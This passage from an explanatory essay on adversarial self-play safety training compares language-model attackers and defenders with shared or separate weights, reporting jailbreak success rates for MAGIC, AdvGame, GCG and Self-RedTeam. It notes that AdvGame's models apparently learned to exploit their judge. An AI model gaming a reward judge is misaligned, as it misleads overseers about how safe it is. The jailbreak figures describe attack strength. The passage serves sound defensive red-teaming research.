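which is generally not zero, because the defender's gradient is an average over the attacks that the attacker currently writes. The two independent coins in matching pennies circled the equilibrium for this reason, although they shared no weights.

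Something similar happens between language models. Wen and colleagues had an untrained attacker and MAGIC's trained attacker each rewrite 600 harmful requests once, then tested the rewrites on five defenders.

| Defender | Untrained attacker | MAGIC attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
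| MAGIC's own defender | 10.5% | 9.0% |

Training made the attacker stronger against every outside model, but against the defender it had trained with, it did no better than an untrained attacker. The defender had learned its partner's patterns of attack, so their games no longer measured how dangerous the attacker was. The result also partly reflects a better defender, which resisted the untrained attacker much better than the original Qwen model did. But a low success rate between two trained partners isn't a general measure of safety, whether or not they share weights.

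AdvGame's models show the same pattern. Against the original Qwen model, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests when allowed ten tries at each. GCG, a method that searches for effective character strings and often finds unreadable ones, succeeded on 61.6%. Against the defender trained with AdvGame's attacker, that attacker's success rate fell to 11.3%, while GCG's fell only to 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately limited their game to readable attacks, so the defender had no practice with unreadable ones.

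In principle, a defender could be safe even against prompts that nobody sends. Wen and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt. Refusing always earns at least zero, so the best reply to any prompt does too. A best reply puts no probability on answers that score below the best one, so every answer the defender might give scores at least zero and is therefore safe. Separate weights make it easier to change the defender's replies without disturbing the attacker, but they provide no training signal about prompts the attacker never writes, and the proof also depends on the defender's replies to those prompts.

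In small games, two players can remain closely coupled even when an update for one leaves the other's estimates alone. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, had one learning agent control both players in several versions of poker while an outside adversary removed some of the first player's legal moves. In the simplest versions, the agent is a table with an entry for each situation. Each situation belongs to one player, so updates for one player don't change the other's entries, although there is nominally one learner. Even so, with a table-based learner in Leduc poker, the first player's average result fell from +0.05 to −3.50 per hand. Kujur proves that if the first player has only one move left in every situation, the opponent's estimates, learned entirely from the hands it plays, converge to those of a best reply to that forced play.

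### A common starting point

Roles with separate weights also share a starting point. The two ABS adapters have no effect at first, so the attacker and defender begin as the same model with different prompts. Each adapter has rank 16, so it can add only 16 independent directions of change to the frozen network's output at each layer. Two full copies can change in more ways, but MAGIC and AdvGame start both copies of Qwen2.5-7B from the same pretraining.

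Both roles therefore start with any gap left by that pretraining, such as the missing fact about the two medicines. Training could fill the gap if the two medicines came up together and the judge penalised the recommendation, but using separate weights makes neither event more likely. Choosing models from different companies would help somewhat, though these models also share many errors.

Even with separate weights, the same judge still scores both roles. In the AdvGame variant whose judge scored answers one at a time, the training rewards looked better for both roles than in the main version, but the defender gave more harmful answers on all three tests. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models learned to exploit the judge. Two players that share no weights can still learn to exploit the same weakness in the judge, because its verdicts determine both players' rewards.

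### Evidence that sharing helps

Researchers who share weights between roles report gains. Cheng and colleagues found that playing Adversarial Taboo improved their models' reasoning. *SPIRAL*'s games also improved reasoning, and Self-RedTeam's defender was safer than one trained on fixed prompts.

These results show that self-play with one model can work well, but not that sharing the model is the reason, since none of the three compares the shared model with two models that learn together. AdvGame suggests that much of the benefit may come from having an opponent that learns. Its defender's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 16.6% when the separate attacker learned only to follow the format, and 8.5% when the attacker also learned to attack.

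Direct comparisons provide better evidence for sharing weights, though that evidence is modest. The shared model had five wins at 14 billion parameters and a small lead in code repair. Against GCG, the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen did slightly better than AdvGame's defender (23.4% against 25.3%, where lower is better). The comparisons in *Tool-R0* and *STRETCH the Boundaries* had opposite results.

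Sharing weights may also make training more stable, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their adapter runs collapsed into nonsense, typically a long row of exclamation marks. At 7 billion parameters and rank 32, the defender's rate of harmful answers on WildGuardTest was 21.7% after 50 steps and 80.7% after 100, compared with 27.9% for the untrained model. The adapters or their settings could have caused the collapse, rather than the separation of weights, and the comparison with Self-RedTeam again doesn't isolate the cause.

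Saving memory is no longer much of a reason to share weights. Two full models need roughly twice the memory of one, and MAGIC used four GPUs for each role. But two adapters on one frozen base need little more memory than the base itself, and La Malfa and colleagues completed a full run with their largest model in five hours on three GPUs.
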